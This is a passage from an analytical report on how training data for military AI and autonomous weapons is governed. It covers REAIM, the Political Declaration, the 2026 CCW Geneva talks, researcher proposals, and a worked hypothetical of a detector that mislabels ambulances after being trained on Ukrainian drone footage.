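| REAIM Call to Action | Political statement | More than 50 states, including China and the United States | Lawful collection, use, sharing, archiving and deletion, with quality controls that cover training data |
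| Political Declaration | Political statement | More than 50 states, including Britain, Denmark and Ukraine | Data sources that a state's own defence personnel can audit, and steps against unintended bias |
| NATO principles | Alliance policy | NATO's 32 members | Traceability, and steps against unintended bias in data sets |

The Call to Action has the most detailed wording on data, but support for REAIM has since narrowed. China did not endorse the blueprint from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States did. Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark I*, a June 2026 report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also raises the concern that REAIM operates outside the UN and does not represent all states.

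The Political Declaration is more useful to a state that trains on someone else's footage. Under it, endorsing states should ensure that their "relevant defense personnel" can audit the data sources behind a military model. Read literally, this means that Britain and Denmark should not use a model trained on Avengers frames unless their own officials can examine how Ukraine collected and labelled them. Ukraine could make that possible by giving a few security-cleared officials access to the platform. But no body hears complaints under the declaration, so a government that skipped the audit would risk little more than embarrassment.

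The General Assembly has addressed data governance in more detail, but only for civilian AI. As *Bytes and Battles* notes, a March 2024 resolution calls for "fair, inclusive, responsible and effective data governance". The resolution's preamble excludes the military domain. Resolution 80/58 of December 2025, the follow-up to resolution 79/239, led to a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026 but created no rules on datasets.

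### Training data in the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible agreement.

The UN's December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), mentions data once, in a clause under which states "should" take measures to prevent and mitigate unintended bias, "including bias in data sets", as much as possible. Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters through machine learning during use. The draft therefore covers learning during use more firmly than the training that comes before it. It has no provision on where footage comes from, who may share it or who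 checks the labels.

States were still debating the bias clause on 2 September 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must". Its delegate argued that armed forces have a duty to take precautions, and that reducing bias is one of them. Peru preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible". Ukraine's position deserves some credit, since it owns the largest documented archive and would have to meet the duty itself. But even a mandatory duty to reduce bias would not require Ukraine to show anyone its data.

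A dispute over the word "traceable" came closer to such an obligation. By mid-2026 the draft required a weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Britain's delegate said that traceability, in technical use, means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, "data lineage" and decision logic. On that reading, a state would need to know which footage had shaped its model. Britain, the first country to get access to Avengers Labs, then suggested dropping the word and referring only to explainability. It said its concern was clarity, and it did not object to keeping the idea if the text tied it to explainability. But the change would have removed the draft's strongest basis for requiring provenance records. Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted to keep traceability.

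Utrecht University proposed a more concrete version, under which states would keep operational logs good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. These logs would help investigators after a strike, but investigators could trace a mistake to specific training frames only if the log also recorded the model version and the archive recorded which frames were used to train it.

On 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft that kept the disputed terms and explained them, according to that day's transcript (United Nations, 2026). He removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons, and Austria regretted the removal. The corresponding paragraph in the December draft had also included an instruction to states not to transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Armenia welcomed the remaining safeguards on bias but wanted the draft to cover transfers and the diversion of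 weapons to other users. Their omission matters for shared training because a model file is far easier to divert than a missile.

Türkiye set the clearest limit on 4 September, when its delegate said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye was ready to accept the report on that understanding, but opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty. The group adopted the report by consensus that evening, as its Chair later told the committee preparing the November conference (United Nations, 2026).

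### What the draft would cover

The Geneva elements apply only to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. On 4 September the Chair recorded the understanding that a system's capability matters, rather than its intended purpose. He also explained that a weapon is covered if people give it a class of targets and it selects which objects to attack. This would include a drone that searches an area for any tank, but not a detector that draws boxes around objects for an analyst, or guidance software that follows a truck a pilot has picked.

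Developers can use the same Avengers frames to train autonomous weapons, intelligence tools and decision-support systems. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would therefore cover the archive only when a company used it to build such a weapon. Resolution 79/239 is better suited to datasets because it also covers intelligence and decision support, but it contains no detailed duties.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would regulate the data indirectly, by limiting what autonomous weapons may target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Unlike a tank, a bus that carries soldiers may be an ordinary bus again by the time a drone strikes it.

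Under the ICRC's proposal, a developer could not use an "infantry" class to choose targets for an autonomous weapon, but could still use frames of people to teach the software when to call off an attack. Both uses need labelled pictures of people, so the rule is hard to enforce by inspecting the dataset. A reviewer would have to look at what the drone does after it detects a person. The ICRC's proposal is still the strongest of the Geneva proposals for preventing labelling errors from killing civilians, because it doesn't depend on annotators guessing who is a combatant.

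### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty grew during 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states had backed the draft as a basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 had a year later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the adopted report understated the progress but was sufficient to start negotiating.

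The decision fell to a CCW review conference in November. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish a binding treaty within a year. A clear majority supported a proposal to finish one by 2028.

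*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the majority made concessions on the last night. The planned "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting, so the exact objections are less certain than the result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

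States will now develop a text without having decided its legal force. Løvold warns that opponents could still delay any move to adopt it as a binding protocol at a later CCW meeting. The bias clause has a fair chance of surviving because it requires little of governments and doesn't make them reveal anything. A duty to disclose training data has almost no chance, since any party can block it and Türkiye has already put its objection on record.

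### Proposals from researchers and the UN

*Bytes and Battles*, by Afina and Grand-Clément, deals more directly with data handling, which it divides into steps at which someone could intervene. Two easily confused steps are cleaning, which removes errors before the data are used, and what the paper calls data hygiene, which keeps the data accurate and relevant afterwards. In the Avengers dataset, hygiene would include relabelling old frames when an object labelled as a howitzer turns out to be an inflatable decoy. The paper also distinguishes benchmark data, which developers use to compare models, from real-world data, which show how a model performs in actual conditions.

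The list of steps doesn't assign responsibility for them. When one state trains a model on another's footage, the state that owns the footage would have to handle collection, labelling and deletion, while the state that trains the model would be responsible for the model itself. Both would need to keep dated records so that others could later check whether each step had taken place.

Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark I* takes stock of ideas from a UNIDIR conference held in March 2025. Staff of the UN human rights office said there that governments and companies should collect only the data their purpose requires, assess the risks to human rights, and give victims access to remedies. For military AI, the suggestions included tests of how data could cause harm, a procedure for handling leaks or misuse, and records that investigators could use after something went wrong.

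These suggestions are useful on timing, because they place the risk assessment before training and call for a leak procedure before any leak occurs. They are weaker on enforcement. The staff wanted data-protection authorities to have enough money and people, but better funding won't help an authority that has no power over a defence ministry. The organisation under investigation would also usually hold the records that would be the main evidence of compliance.

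The Dutch defence ministry estimates that data governance takes about 80% of the effort of getting an AI system to work. At the same conference, it presented a division of labour in which a central office sets the framework and individual commands are responsible for their own data. The same division could work in Ukraine, with its defence ministry setting the labelling rules and each brigade responsible for the dates and places attached to its recordings.

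The Global Commission on REAIM, formed in 2023, had 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers. It called for legal compliance to be built into systems from the start and asked governments to apply existing law rather than assume they were starting from nothing. Training data was one subject among many, as the commission's work covered technology, international security, responsibility and regulation. All its members served in a personal capacity and could recommend good practice to ministries, but they had no power to check whether ministries followed the advice.

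Such advice may have the most effect during procurement. UNODA (2026) lists a briefing on a SIPRI study of military AI procurement, which treats procurement as the phase when states set requirements and carry out legal reviews and assurance. A defence ministry could refuse to buy any detector that lacks a description of its training data. It would then have this evidence before the weapon entered service, and the rule would not need agreement among 128 states. UNIDIR is also developing a framework for responsible behaviour by military AI companies, which could standardise what suppliers have to provide.

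### A detector trained on another state's footage

A hypothetical case helps show which of these ideas would work in practice. A British company trains a model to detect military trucks on 100,000 Avengers frames, and Britain installs it in 1,000 drones. Six months later, Ukrainian staff discover that annotators labelled 400 ambulances as military trucks. Five measures could have prevented the mistake or limited the damage.

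| Measure | Who acts, and when | Evidence that it happened | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared documentation | Ukraine, before training | Cleared British officials compare it with random frames on the platform | Gaps in the archive |
| Conditions of use | Both governments, in the licence | A check of the model at download, then inspections | The drone's software |
| Common test set | A joint team, before download and after updates | A signed score for one exact version of the model | Hints about the test frames |
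| Incident reports | British forces, after a suspected error | Comparison with strike records and outside evidence | Locations and tactics |
| Withdrawal of faulty frames | Ukraine, then the company and the British forces | Training logs, and checks of the model on each drone | The size of the drone fleet |

Documentation would have helped earliest. If a description of the dataset had listed no ambulance class, British officials would have asked where the ambulances had gone. They could have confirmed the answer by viewing frames on the Ukrainian platform and taking away only their notes. Ukraine could have hidden gaps in its coverage of Russian equipment by giving ranges for military classes and exact figures only for ambulances and civilian vehicles.

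The licence could limit the model to vehicles and require a pilot to choose each target. Ukraine can verify the first limit when the company downloads the model, because a standard detector has a fixed number of class outputs and testers can see what each one responds to. The company could later add an infantry class at home. This wouldn't necessarily take a large archive, since the TNO detector learned each of its classes from only 24 photographs. Whether a pilot must choose each target depends on the software around the detector, which Ukraine would have to inspect on the drone.

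A common test set is easier to protect. Ukraine would keep the frames on its platform, and a joint team would run the British model on them. The frames would include several hundred ambulances from flights outside the training data. The team would record the cryptographic hashes of the test set and the model before the run, so that neither side could swap a file later, and would sign the score afterward. A Danish buyer could check that the model on offer was the one that passed, without seeing the frames.

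Scores reveal very little about the pictures behind them. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so one test reveals at most

log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits.

Fifty tests would reveal about 500 bits, while a half-megabyte frame contains 4 million, so a company could not reconstruct the frames from its test scores. But if it submitted a model that responded only to one rare radar vehicle, the score would suggest whether that vehicle was in the test set, which is sensitive information. Ukraine could prevent most of this leakage by limiting the number of tests and reporting only whether a model had passed.

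Incident reports are the hardest to verify, because an army can choose not to file them, but allies would still benefit from sharing them. If Britain, Denmark and Ukraine each saw the same detector mark two ambulances as trucks, each might dismiss the errors as chance. Six similar reports together would suggest a problem with the labels. A report could give the model version, the type of error and the weather without naming the place or unit.

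Withdrawal starts well and then gets harder. The platform's logs can show which training runs used the 400 frames, and Ukraine can block the frames the same day. The company must then retrain the model, and someone has to update the drones. An inspector could read the model's hash from 60 drones chosen at random. If one drone in twenty still had the old version, the chance of finding none would be

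0.95^60 = 4.6%.

Britain might not let Ukrainian inspectors into its depots, but British auditors could do the check and send Ukraine a signed result. Most of the old models at the front would disappear anyway as crews used up the drones, while models on drones in storage or sold abroad would last much longer.

Ukraine and Britain could adopt shared documentation and the common test set now, through the licence, because both work while the footage stays in Ukraine. With the platform, unlike with a published dataset, the owner can log each training run and refuse the next one if a partner breaks the terms.

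### Why rivals may refuse

Enemies have none of this leverage over each other. Russia does not train on Ukraine's platform, and neither side would let the other see its logs. Afina and Mannsperger explain that the usual methods of arms control also work poorly for AI. Outsiders can detect nuclear activity from its physical traces, but they can't prove that a weapon uses AI just because it seems to behave intelligently. Digital forensics could settle whether it does, but only if the states involved were far more open with each other than they are.

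One speaker at the UNIDIR conference considered computer chips the most practical thing to monitor, since a small number of manufacturers make them and they carry serial numbers. This may work for the largest AI models. It would not work for detectors. Training one on all 5 million Avengers frames for 100 passes takes about 7.5 × 10^19 operations. A single data-centre chip that sustained 300 trillion operations a second would need

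7.5 × 10^19 ÷ (3 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. A state could do that on one machine in an office, and it could show inspectors a clean dataset while training on another.

Rivals also have good reasons to fear honest disclosure. A shared test set of camouflaged tanks would show the enemy which camouflage works. A list of object classes would reveal what a drone is trained to detect, and incident reports would show where it fails. Distrust is a problem even in peacetime. China's disarmament ambassador told the UNIDIR conference that Beijing sees export controls as an attempt to contain China's development, and China might view foreign conditions on military data the same way. Chinese and American experts have struggled even with vocabulary, because one Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security".

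Rivals could more plausibly agree on a test set of people and things they must not attack. A neutral host such as the ICRC could collect pictures of marked ambulances, hospitals, medics and people surrendering, taken in different weather and from a drone's height. The collection would contain no one's weapons or tactics. Each army could run the test privately, without revealing its model or score, though outsiders would have to take its word that it had run the test. An army could misuse the pictures to train a drone to target ambulances, but it can already find photographs of ambulances online.
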